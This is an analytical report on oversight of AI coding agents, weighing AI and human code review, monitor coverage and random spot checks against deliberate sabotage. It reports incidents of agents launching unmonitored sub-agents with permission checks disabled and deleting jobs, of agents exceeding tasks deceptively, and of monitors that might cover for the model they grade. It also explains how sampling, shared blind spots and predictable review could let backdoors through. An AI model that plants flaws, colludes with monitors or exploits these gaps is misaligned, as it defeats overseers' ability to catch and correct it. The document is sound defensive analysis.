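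An AI reviewer reads the change as text, usually along with the surrounding code and a description of the task. It might notice that any customer can download anyone else's invoice, even though the tests pass and the code breaks no rule. The reviewer that Anthropic described in April 2026, a Claude model with written instructions, looks for common errors, obvious security vulnerabilities, and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Looking for mismatches matters most for catching sabotage, because tests and analysers are poor at finding functions that nobody asked for. But an AI reviewer's judgement can change from one run to the next, and nobody can list in advance what it will miss.

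Anthropic also tests security rules that must always hold. If two machines should never exchange network traffic, a test checks that they can't. Such a test works equally well whether a mistake or a saboteur broke the rule, but somebody has to think of the rule first.

Monitors work from a record of the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and, where available, the reasoning it wrote down. A monitor can catch an agent that writes out a plan to cause harm, even if the resulting code looks harmless, but it cannot help with code whose history nobody recorded.

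### How well AI reviewers find ordinary bugs

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) collects evidence that coding agents can take over from human reviewers. Some of this evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in public Python projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own tests. An early version of GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the problems, and SWE-agent, one of the first coding agents, solved about 12.5%. The best agents exceeded 50% by late 2024, on a subset with verified solutions, and 70% by late 2025. Monperrus puts the best agents of 2026 above 80%.

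These scores measure repair rather than review. SWE-bench gives the model a description of the fault, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether there is one, usually in a change that has none. A model that repairs programs well probably also reads them well. But a safety case needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and these scores provide neither.

The direct evidence about reviewing is older and less precise. Monperrus cites CodeReviewer, a 2022 system trained on proposed code changes and people's comments on them. On a significant part of its test set, its comments were at least comparable to those of trained human reviewers. Other research that Monperrus cites found that people's review comments are mostly about style, minor improvements and what the author intended, so a system could match them without finding many bugs. A separate industry evaluation found that AI reviewers detect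 the same categories of defect as people, including security weaknesses, but the share they catch in each category would need to be measured separately.

The results are more encouraging in security. According to Monperrus, AI scanners already outperform many human reviewers on standard vulnerability benchmarks, and the latest models can beat traditional static analysers at finding vulnerabilities. This is relevant to backdoors, which can take the form of ordinary vulnerabilities. But the vulnerabilities in these benchmarks are mostly accidental, and nobody chose them to evade the model being tested.

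Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret because they often describe a whole process. The share of changes that the Claude Code team later had to undo fell by more than 40%, but AI review, better coding models and more thorough testing may all have contributed. Researchers need to know how many flaws there were to find before they can calculate a detection rate, and the simplest way is to plant the flaws themselves. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, found that AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of planted flaws, and that a second vendor's reviewer caught about two thirds of those a Claude reviewer missed.

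### The case for ending human inspection

Monperrus uses this evidence, without reporting new experiments, to argue that agents should replace human code review for most changes. The paper claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people, and that the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people review it, cannot last.

Code review has four accepted purposes: finding defects, keeping the style consistent, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. An AI agent can consult the full file, tests, history and documentation together, and can fix defects as well as report them. It can also explain each change in writing. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and authors routinely wait more than a day for useful comments.

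Human review of agent-written code is the usual compromise, but Monperrus calls the assurance it provides illusory. Reviewers approve hundreds of lines of plausible code because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and review becomes more of a formality. Anthropic's report that human review has become a bottleneck supports the claim about the queue.

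The paper's remedy is less drastic than its title suggests. A separate agent would review each change, and people would step in when it was unsure. People would still approve changes above a set risk threshold, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The Claude Code team already uses a similar process, in which a classifier determines how many people must approve a change.

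Monperrus answers five objections:

- *Missed defects.* A person who doesn't understand a change will usually say so, while a model may silently approve it. Monperrus would require several different reviewers to agree, and would train them to admit uncertainty.
- *Shared blind spots.* A model may fail to notice the kind of vulnerability that its own family tends to write. Monperrus would give security approval to models that specialise in security.
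- *Manipulation.* Attackers can try to mislead AI reviewers in ways that don't work on people. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this.
- *Architecture.* A reviewer may not understand a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places to protect it.
- *Accountability.* Legal and organisational rules assume that a named person made the decision. Monperrus would send uncertain or high-risk changes to a person, and leave ethical questions mainly to the stages before coding and after release.

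These answers are more convincing for mistakes than for sabotage, and none of the five objections considers an agent that plants a flaw on purpose. Several answers depend on the reviewer asking for help, but a reviewer with the same blind spot as the code's author would see nothing to report, and one with the same aims might choose not to report what it sees. A risk threshold is more robust because a team can set it by a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to review every change to the login code.

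Monperrus also argues that human review loses value as agents improve, because fewer defects remain that only a person would catch. That is plausible for ordinary bugs, but human review is valuable against sabotage partly because the reader doesn't share the model's aims, and that advantage remains as models improve. In the AISI incident, for example, a human maintainer refused the agent's malicious code.

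### Ten sabotaged changes in a million

Even a very good AI reviewer leaves people a lot of work, because sabotage is presumably rare. Consider again a company that merges 1,000,000 changes a year, of which 10 contain sabotage. Suppose its AI reviewer flags 90% of the sabotaged changes and 1% of the innocent ones. It will then flag 9 sabotaged changes and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 1 in 1,100 flagged changes will contain sabotage.

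Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. If *s* is the share of changes that contain sabotage, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is

*s* × *d* / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

When *s* is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent changes flagged per year | Sabotaged changes flagged | Chance that a given flag is real |
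|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |

The flags are still useful. If investigating a change takes half an hour, the 10,000 flags in the top row take about 5,000 hours, a year's work for two or three people. Investigating every change would take 500,000 hours. The reviewer's approval also lowers the chance that a change contains sabotage from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 990,000.

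Adding reviewers creates more false alarms for people to investigate. If three reviewers must all approve a change, as Monperrus suggests, and each independently flags 1% of innocent changes, people will have to investigate about 30,000 innocent changes a year. The company would catch more sabotage only if its investigators could keep up.

In practice, many of the 10,000 flags would point to real but accidental bugs. That makes the work more worthwhile, but it also makes the nine sabotaged changes look like ordinary bugs. An engineer might repair them and move on without learning that the model plants flaws and that all its other work is suspect. But the company needs to recognise only one of the nine as deliberate to learn this. If investigators had a 20% chance of recognising each one, and those chances were independent, they would have an 87% chance of recognising at least one.

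People who investigate mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from by trial and reward. Automated monitors flagged environments in which a model could cheat, and a person had to judge each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. People wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

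Flaws in those environments were common. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. If 10% of items are flawed, about 91% of the flags raised by the monitor in the example are correct. People who dismiss correct flags even when flaws are that common will find it much harder to take a flag seriously when only one flag in 1,100 is real. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

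A second automated filter can reduce the number of flags people must review. In April, Anthropic reported that monitors of its internal agents flagged about 1% of the traffic they examined and that a second filter discarded 95% of one monitor's flags. When staff added five staged examples of misconduct to a day's traffic, the second filter kept four. A filter that performed this way in the example would leave people with about 500 false alarms and 7 real cases, or roughly one real case in 70. That is a big improvement, but the filter would also discard about two real cases. Five examples are too few to estimate its accuracy well.

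A filter also reflects its designers' priorities. Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the system didn't pass either case on to a person. The company thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on more serious risks.

Even when a case reaches people, they may not recognise it as sabotage. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but said in April that it had not measured how well they work. It warned that the investigations might not reliably catch subtler forms without unambiguous evidence. A backdoor that looks like a careless mistake would not provide such evidence.

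### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

Two copies of a model can make the same mistake. If the first copy misreads the request, the second may misread it the same way and conclude that the code does what was asked. If a risky habit was common in the model's training data, one copy may write code that way and the other may approve it. This may be why Claude Opus repeatedly failed the same tests in paddo's account. The security specialist that Monperrus proposes would help with flaws that take expertise to see, but it would help much less if it shared an underlying model with the AI that wrote the code.

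Reviewers also depend on what the code's author gives them to read. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They applied three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer based on disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They point out that an agent submits its code with its own explanation of what it did and why. Human reviewers tend to accept the stated intention, which makes their review less independent. An AI reviewer that reads the same explanation could have the same problem. A team could reduce it by giving the reviewer the original request and withholding the agent's explanation until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

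They are also concerned about a problem that develops over months. Code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate in the repository, where agents consult them for the next task and reviewers use them to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, the tests that should reveal it can have the same one. Changing the reviewer, even to a model from another company, then helps less than it should, because the flaw looks normal in the code being reviewed. A team can limit this by keeping some tests that its agents can neither read nor edit, as StrongDM did with its scenarios.

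Still, reviewers from different companies should miss fewer of the same sabotaged changes than copies of one model would. In the earlier two-reviewer example, if the second reviewer missed a third of what the first had missed, about one sabotaged change would get through every three years, compared with one every ten years if their errors were independent.

AI reviewers could also let flaws through on purpose. Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview during its training and testing, so those models could in principle have covered for it. To check, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. In some small trials, a model acting as a monitor had a tempting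 chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Nothing concerning happened, but Anthropic cautions that the situations were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

Having people read randomly chosen transcripts is the most persuasive part of this check, because a dishonest grader cannot influence which ones they read. This would reveal widespread collusion, but it could easily miss a few dishonest verdicts among a very large number.

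### Trusted monitors

One response to the problem of shared aims is to use a trusted monitor, often an older or less capable model that the developer has more reason to trust than the model it monitors. An older model has a longer record of use, and one that is bad at keeping secrets would have had trouble hiding a harmful aim over that time. But a weaker model may not understand the code it reviews, so it could approve something dangerous.

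The best choice of monitor depends on its purpose, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the newest model writes the code, a copy of it can spot 90% of planted flaws, and an older model can spot 60%. The copy is the better reviewer for ordinary bugs. But sabotage occurs only if the author is hostile, and in that case its copy is probably hostile too. If the copy has a 30% chance of being honest in that situation, and never reports a flaw when it isn't, it catches only 27% of the sabotage (0.9 × 0.3). If the older model has a 95% chance of being honest, it catches 57% (0.6 × 0.95). The copy would be the better choice only if its chance of being honest were above about 63%. A team that picks its reviewer by scores on ordinary bugs could therefore pick the wrong one for sabotage, though it can also use both.

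Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different kinds of monitors. In April, Anthropic used the older Opus 4.6 to monitor the much more capable Mythos Preview. By August, it was also using the newer Opus 4.8 as a monitor, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model, one of the most capable kind, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's monitor is more likely to understand a capable agent's work, but the company needs a separate argument that the monitor is honest.

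The dilemma is less severe when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. A weak model may not recognize that a line of code is dangerous, but it can recognize a sentence stating that the line is meant to cause harm. This depends on the agent writing down its plans candidly. According to figures thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to its training rewards in 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. thezvi adds that Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

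An AI review is also easier to repeat than a human approval. Once a company has some trust in a more capable model, it can use that model to reread old code and records. Anthropic counts later review of past code, by people or by AI models, among its ways of detecting harm. A backdoor then has to get past both current and future reviewers, but later review provides little protection if someone uses the backdoor first.

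### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal coding agents mainly after the agents have acted. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving around 30 minutes later. Anthropic runs its traffic through several automated stages, and people then look at roughly 30 to 50 cases a week. By September, Anthropic was accepting more than 30,000 changes a day. If the number of cases had not risen by then, people would have looked at about one case for every few thousand changes.

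A monitor's risk score can arrive after a change has been reviewed or merged. A company that merges 30,000 changes a day merges about 625 every half hour. The delay matters little when engineers can still prevent or undo the harm, for example by removing a backdoor before anyone uses it, but it matters a great deal when the harm is immediate or permanent. Anthropic therefore treats this kind of monitoring as a defence against threats it can recover from, and relies on other measures to block the rest.

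These blocking measures include automated review of infrastructure code before it is merged. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic also uses either isolated environments or classifiers that can stop an action. In April it said that it had not evaluated either of these against its sabotage pathways. Anthropic said in August that, after the summer's incidents, it had added a classifier to its tests of models' hacking skills. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This shows that monitoring can work in real time, at least where the forbidden behaviour is easy to define, but sabotage in code is much harder to define.

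Anthropic's monitors do not cover all of its agents' work. In April they covered the majority, and by the end of August the company had extended them to most of the remaining internal use of its frontier models as agents. It omits details of the gaps from its public reports to keep them out of future training data. This is sensible, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment that the gaps are tolerable.

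The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that coverage can also get worse without anyone intending it. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules. Exceptions to the agents' permissions accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each of these decisions may seem reasonable at the time, but sabotage is so rare that a rule against it could catch nothing for years and still be worth keeping.

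They also found control decisions with no publicly named owner. For example, one named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody is publicly named as responsible for withdrawing it. The analysis rests on public descriptions, so someone inside the company may well have that job. One of its methods also assumes that everyone is doing their best under pressure, which would be false of an agent trying to defeat its controls. The researchers want developers to publish summary indicators of how their controls are working and to give the complete data to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

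### When nobody was watching

A case that Anthropic disclosed in August, described by both ai.rud.is and thezvi, shows what can happen when agents run outside the monitors' coverage. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and no monitor covered them. One of these agents then deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion.

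Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, since it fits the pattern of overreach in other incidents, but Anthropic can't confirm it because there is no monitoring record. The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. The agents were discovered only because they caused visible damage. If one of them had added a backdoor to a program and changed nothing else, the company would have had no alarm or record of it.

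Another lapse in the August report lasted much longer, though it concerned misuse by people rather than sabotage. According to ai.rud.is, filters against biological weapons work were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for a group of about 50,000 contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse. An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody was recording. A company can tell the difference by regularly passing staged examples through its live monitors, as Anthropic did on a small scale with its second-stage filter.

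Sometimes the records exist but nobody looks at them. The earliest of the three hacking cases that Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from members of the US Congress that Rep. Casar's office published. A fourth case, from January, went undetected even longer.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list of agents' misbehaviour, suggests that better monitoring coverage would help a lot. In 25 of the incidents, an agent exceeded its task and was deceptive in some way, and in five it took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, the list can include only incidents that somebody discovered, and an agent that successfully erased its logs would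 be less likely to appear on it.

In its risk assessment of February and March 2026, METR concluded that internal agents at the four companies it examined plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

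## Weighing human review and random samples

When people stop reading code, the protection a company loses depends on how many flaws they would have found. Researchers have measured how often programmers detect security flaws by planting them in short pieces of code and asking programmers to review the code. A company can also use these rates to help work out what it can learn by having people read a small random sample of its changes.

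### How often people find security flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Each version contained one of two vulnerabilities. The first was SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a database treats what a user types as a command. The second let users enter a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

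A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code wrote passwords to an error log and protected them with an outdated method. Some participants got no special instructions, and others learned that the researchers were interested in security.

| Experiment | Asked to look for security flaws? | Flaw | Reviewers who found it |
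|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| 2021 | No | Negative numbers accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| 2022 | No | Passwords in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| 2022 | No | Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| 2022 | Yes | Passwords in the error log | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| 2022 | Yes | Outdated password protection | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Across both of the 2022 flaws, reviewers detected 12% without the instruction and 54% with it. Security checklists did not significantly improve detection any further, even when the researchers wrote one specifically for that code.

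Many of the people who missed the flaws said they had been focused on something else, such as the structure of the code, or that they lacked the necessary knowledge. Three thought finding such a flaw was not their job. This fits what happens in real projects. In the 2021 paper, Braz and colleagues cite research showing that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws.

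Reviewers often miss a vulnerability even when they know the code contains one. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants that there was a vulnerability and let them look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection then found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did. Someone doing a spot check has less reason to suspect any given change, because nearly all the changes they read contain no sabotage.

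Reviewers can recognise many kinds of problem. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. But the comments record only what reviewers noticed, so they can't show what share of problems reviewers catch.

A detection rate of about one half seems a reasonable estimate for a programmer who reads a short change carefully with security in mind. Specialists may do better, since two security engineers who tried the 2022 task beforehand each found both flaws. Real reviewers also know their project, which the participants did not. But they have more to read, and the planted flaws resembled common mistakes and had not been chosen to escape notice, so one half could easily be too high for sabotage.

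The 12% figure supports Monperrus's low opinion of routine review, but the 54% figure suggests that careful readers provide some assurance. But people are not necessarily better readers than AI models. The AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested had higher detection rates, although on different flaws. On an April 2026 benchmark of sabotaged research code, people helped by AI were slightly worse than the best model at finding the sabotage. The main reason to keep human readers is that they don't share the model's aims.

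### Reading speed, size and fatigue

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs, written by developers using a method that includes reviewing their own work. Reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in the code. Review speed mattered even after the researchers accounted for differences in developers' ability.

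AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a larger set of data from the technology company Cisco, covering 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time. The article recommends reading at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes because concentration fades. It concludes that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

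The company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with if much of their code is repetitive. The advice does agree with Kemerer and Paulk's results, but it was hard to follow even then. The Cisco reviews covered 3.2 million lines and averaged 1,280 each, more than three times the recommended maximum.

Coding agents make human review much harder. Reading at 200 lines an hour, the hypothetical engineer would need 20 hours a week, or four one-hour sessions every working day. Some programmers produce far more code than this engineer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Reading that much at the same speed would take 50 to 100 hours a week.

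Readers also pay less attention to each file when a change is long. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 public projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Readers also tire as they work down the list. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), 34 people found a planted defect when its file came first, and 18 found it when the file came last. A team can counter this by keeping each session short and giving different readers the files in a different order.

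The number of comments is a poor measure of how well someone has read the code. In the study of 182 projects, files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, possibly because people comment most on difficult code, which would have more bugs anyway. Very small pull requests also led to more later bugs than those with about ten files, perhaps because reviewers saw too little of the surrounding code. Someone doing a spot check should therefore be able to open the rest of the program, not just the changed lines.

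### How people review code written by AI

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61% said they want more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. When they still had doubts about a change, 44% would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a human had.

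People's behaviour only partly matches this. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the code with that label for up to 60% longer, and many said they had read it more thoroughly. But the size of their eye jumps did not change, which suggests that they were not reading in finer detail. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

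*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code themselves, rated four pieces of code. Telling them that the author had used AI made no measurable difference to their ratings, but they rated identical code as less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Someone doing a spot check would therefore do better not to know who submitted the change.

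Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, yet some engineers left no comments on them. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Participants in an experiment have less at stake than engineers responsible for a product, but they also have less other work waiting.

How well reviewers catch errors probably depends more on the code's complexity than on whether it is labelled as human or AI. The survey by Rahman and colleagues describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A company can respond by sending back any change a reader can't follow, without first having to show that anything is wrong.

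An agent's own explanation can also influence the reader, as the Oxford and SaferAI researchers warned. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors added notes to guide the reviewer, and those reviews found barely any defects. Authors might have corrected their mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. According to AgileConnection, a closer look at 300 of these reviews clearly supported the first explanation, since reviewers often argued with the notes and examined other parts of the code. That is reassuring about honest authors, but a saboteur would not want to correct the flaw.

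Agents' explanations may also speed up approval. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that when agents' pull requests had better-structured descriptions, people responded to them and finished with them sooner. The study was observational, so those pull requests may simply have contained easier or better changes.

The original request is a more useful guide, because a person usually wrote it. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, and seven of those compared the code with the prompt to check that the model had done what was asked. Making this comparison is a direct way to look for functions that nobody requested. Human readers, like AI reviewers, should therefore see the request before the agent's explanation.

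Human reviewers should probably also read the code before they see an AI reviewer's comments. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers had 29 professional developers review code, in some cases starting from a review by ChatGPT. The developers adopted 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it had flagged. They saved no time, because they had to check its comments. A human who looks only at the places an AI has flagged provides little independent check. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better comments might lead people to rely on them even more.

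*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that people merged many flawed AI-written security changes in public projects, which lacked such precautions. Rejections were often due to inactivity or missing tests rather than a clear technical fault. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which many agents' pull requests received no human review. The exact share is uncertain because a missing review record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), review records cover 5.4% of the pull requests from Codex and 51.2% of those from Copilot, GitHub's coding agent.

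### Understanding and responsibility

Reading code also teaches people how a program works, which helps them notice problems later. Similarly, Andres Freund's familiarity with login times led him to the XZ backdoor.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited the code directly, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and made fewer mistakes, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend the game without the agent, and the agent group did little better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

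The agent group could inspect every edit before accepting it. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though they may also have been less careful in other ways. The experiment mainly compares writing code with supervising an agent, so it suggests that people lose some understanding even when they still review the code. The participants were students working on a single small task with an older model, but experienced programmers share the concern. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 regular users of coding agents, of whom 12 worried about losing their understanding of their code and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review.

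*Plausible Is Not Enough* cites interviews suggesting that review by colleagues also makes the author's responsibility for code a shared one, and that this is harder to sustain when an AI model is the reviewer. In the paper's own survey, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. After an incident, investigators can ask someone who read the change what it was supposed to do. An engineer who approved it without reading it may be just as accountable formally but can tell them much less.

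Random spot checks can restore only a little of this understanding. A person who reads one change in 50 will learn something about the program, but won't necessarily know how the other 49 work.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose people read a share *f* of all changes, chosen at random, and a reader finds the flaw in a sabotaged change with probability *d*. The chance that any one sabotaged change falls into the sample and the reader catches it is *f* × *d*. It therefore escapes with probability 1 − *f* × *d*. If there are *k* sabotaged changes, the chance of finding at least one is

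1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ᵏ

The table uses a detection rate of 50% for careful readers and 12% for routine reviewers, close to the rates in the 2022 experiment.

| Changes that people read | Detection rate | 1 sabotaged change | 10 sabotaged changes | 100 sabotaged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 100% | 12% | 12% | 72% | Nearly 100% |

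By this estimate, companies lost a lot of protection when people stopped reading code. Routine reviewers find only 12% of flaws, but if they read every change, they have a 72% chance of catching at least one of a saboteur's ten attempts. Careful reviewers who read a 2% sample have a 10% chance, and would have to read about 24% of all changes to match the routine reviewers. The comparison assumes that routine reviewers actually read every change, which few could do at the rate agents now produce code.

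A sample is therefore likely to reveal frequent sabotage but miss rare sabotage, though finding even one case would make the rest of the model's work suspect.

A company can find no sabotage in a random sample of its code changes and still have hundreds of sabotaged changes. Suppose it merges 1,000,000 changes a year, and people carefully read 20,000 of them and catch half of the sabotage in what they read. Each sabotaged change then has a 1% chance of being caught. If there were 298 sabotaged changes, the chance of catching none would be 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%. Finding no sabotage therefore lets the company rule out, at 95% confidence, more than about 300 sabotaged changes, but not fewer. This limit is roughly 3 / (*f* × *d*), where *f* is the fraction of changes read and *d* is the fraction of flaws that readers find in them. If readers find only 12% of flaws, the limit rises to about 1,250.

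The company in the earlier examples had ten sabotaged changes, far below either limit, so careful readers would still find nothing 90% of the time. If a manager initially thought that ten sabotaged changes and none were equally likely, a clean result should lower their estimate of the chance of ten only from 50% to about 47%. To rule out ten at 95% confidence, people would have to read about 52% of all changes. Even reading every change could not rule out a single sabotaged one at that confidence, because a reader with a 50% detection rate would miss it half the time.

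At half an hour per change, a 2% sample takes 10,000 hours a year. If each reader can manage four hours of close reading a day for 220 days, the company needs 11 or 12 readers. A 52% sample would take 260,000 hours, or about 300 readers.

The sample also has to grow with the amount of code. According to Help Net Security, one way oversight gradually weakens is that review requirements stay the same while pull requests multiply. If the company kept reading 20,000 changes a year while its output doubled, *f* would fall from 2% to 1%, and there could be up to about 600 sabotaged changes even if the review found none.

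### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the selection is random. A person or program outside the agents' control has to choose the changes after the agents have finished them. If an agent could tell in advance which changes people would read, it could behave well on those, and a clean sample would be almost no evidence about the rest. The formula does not address whether the prospect of a spot check changes an agent's behaviour.

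It also assumes that *d* is accurate for sabotage. A company can estimate *d* by secretly adding test flaws to the sampled changes and removing them before release. If readers find 100 of 200 test flaws, *d* for those flaws is probably between 43% and 57%. But the people who write the test flaws may not think of the kind a model would choose. The estimate also applies only to flaws that a reader could recognise from the change and the code around it.

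A less obvious assumption is that readers succeed or fail independently on each sabotaged change. Suppose all the sabotaged changes contain the same kind of flaw, and there is a 50% chance that the company's readers always recognise it and a 50% chance that they never do. The average detection rate is still 50%. But with 100 sabotaged changes and a 2% sample, the chance of finding at least one falls from 63% to 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many sabotaged changes there are. Using readers with different training reduces this problem.

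Finally, the formula counts a flaw as found even if the reader takes it for an honest mistake and fixes it. If readers recognise one in five of the flaws they find as deliberate, the chance of discovering the sabotage when 100 of the million changes contain it drops from 63% to 18%.

### Choosing changes by risk

A company can improve its chances by reading more of the code where a backdoor would do the most harm, such as the code for logins, payments and updates. Suppose 50,000 of its million changes affect this sensitive code, and people can still read 20,000 changes a year with a 50% detection rate. The table compares three ways of allocating these reviews when ten changes are sabotaged.

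| Which changes people read | Chance of finding at least one if 8 of the 10 are in sensitive code | Chance if all 10 are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from all the code | 10% | 10% |
| 20,000 from sensitive code | 83% | 0% |
| 15,000 from sensitive code and 5,000 from the rest | 73% | 3% |

The gain is large if the company has correctly judged where sabotage is likely. Even if it hasn't, the readers protect the code where a flaw would be most harmful. But they can't find sabotage in code they never sample. If all 20,000 readings are of sensitive code and the readers find no sabotage, the company can rule out more than about 13 sabotaged changes there, compared with 300 for a sample of all changes. It would still have learned nothing about the 950,000 changes outside the sensitive code.

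The mixed approach gives up some of that gain to keep a small chance of catching sabotage elsewhere. Even if reviewers read 5,000 changes to the less sensitive code and found no sabotage, the company couldn't rule out about 1,100 sabotaged changes there. That might be acceptable if the code can't do much damage, which depends on what the rest of the system allows it to do.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as sensitive. A fixed list of files that agents cannot edit is safer than risk scores from a model, but it will miss some dangerous changes. This is because a program's parts often depend on one another in ways its owners have forgotten or, if nobody read the code, never knew.

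## Judging whether spot checks deter a model

Spot checks can deter sabotage as well as catch it. If careful reviewers read 2% of changes and catch half the sabotage they read, they have a 1% chance of catching any one sabotaged change. But if the possibility of review deters a model from sabotage, the spot checks also protect the 98% of changes that nobody reads. Tax authorities rely on this effect because they can audit only a small share of returns. Whether it works on an AI model depends on the model's information, its goals and how it weighs risks.

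### When the risk of getting caught is enough

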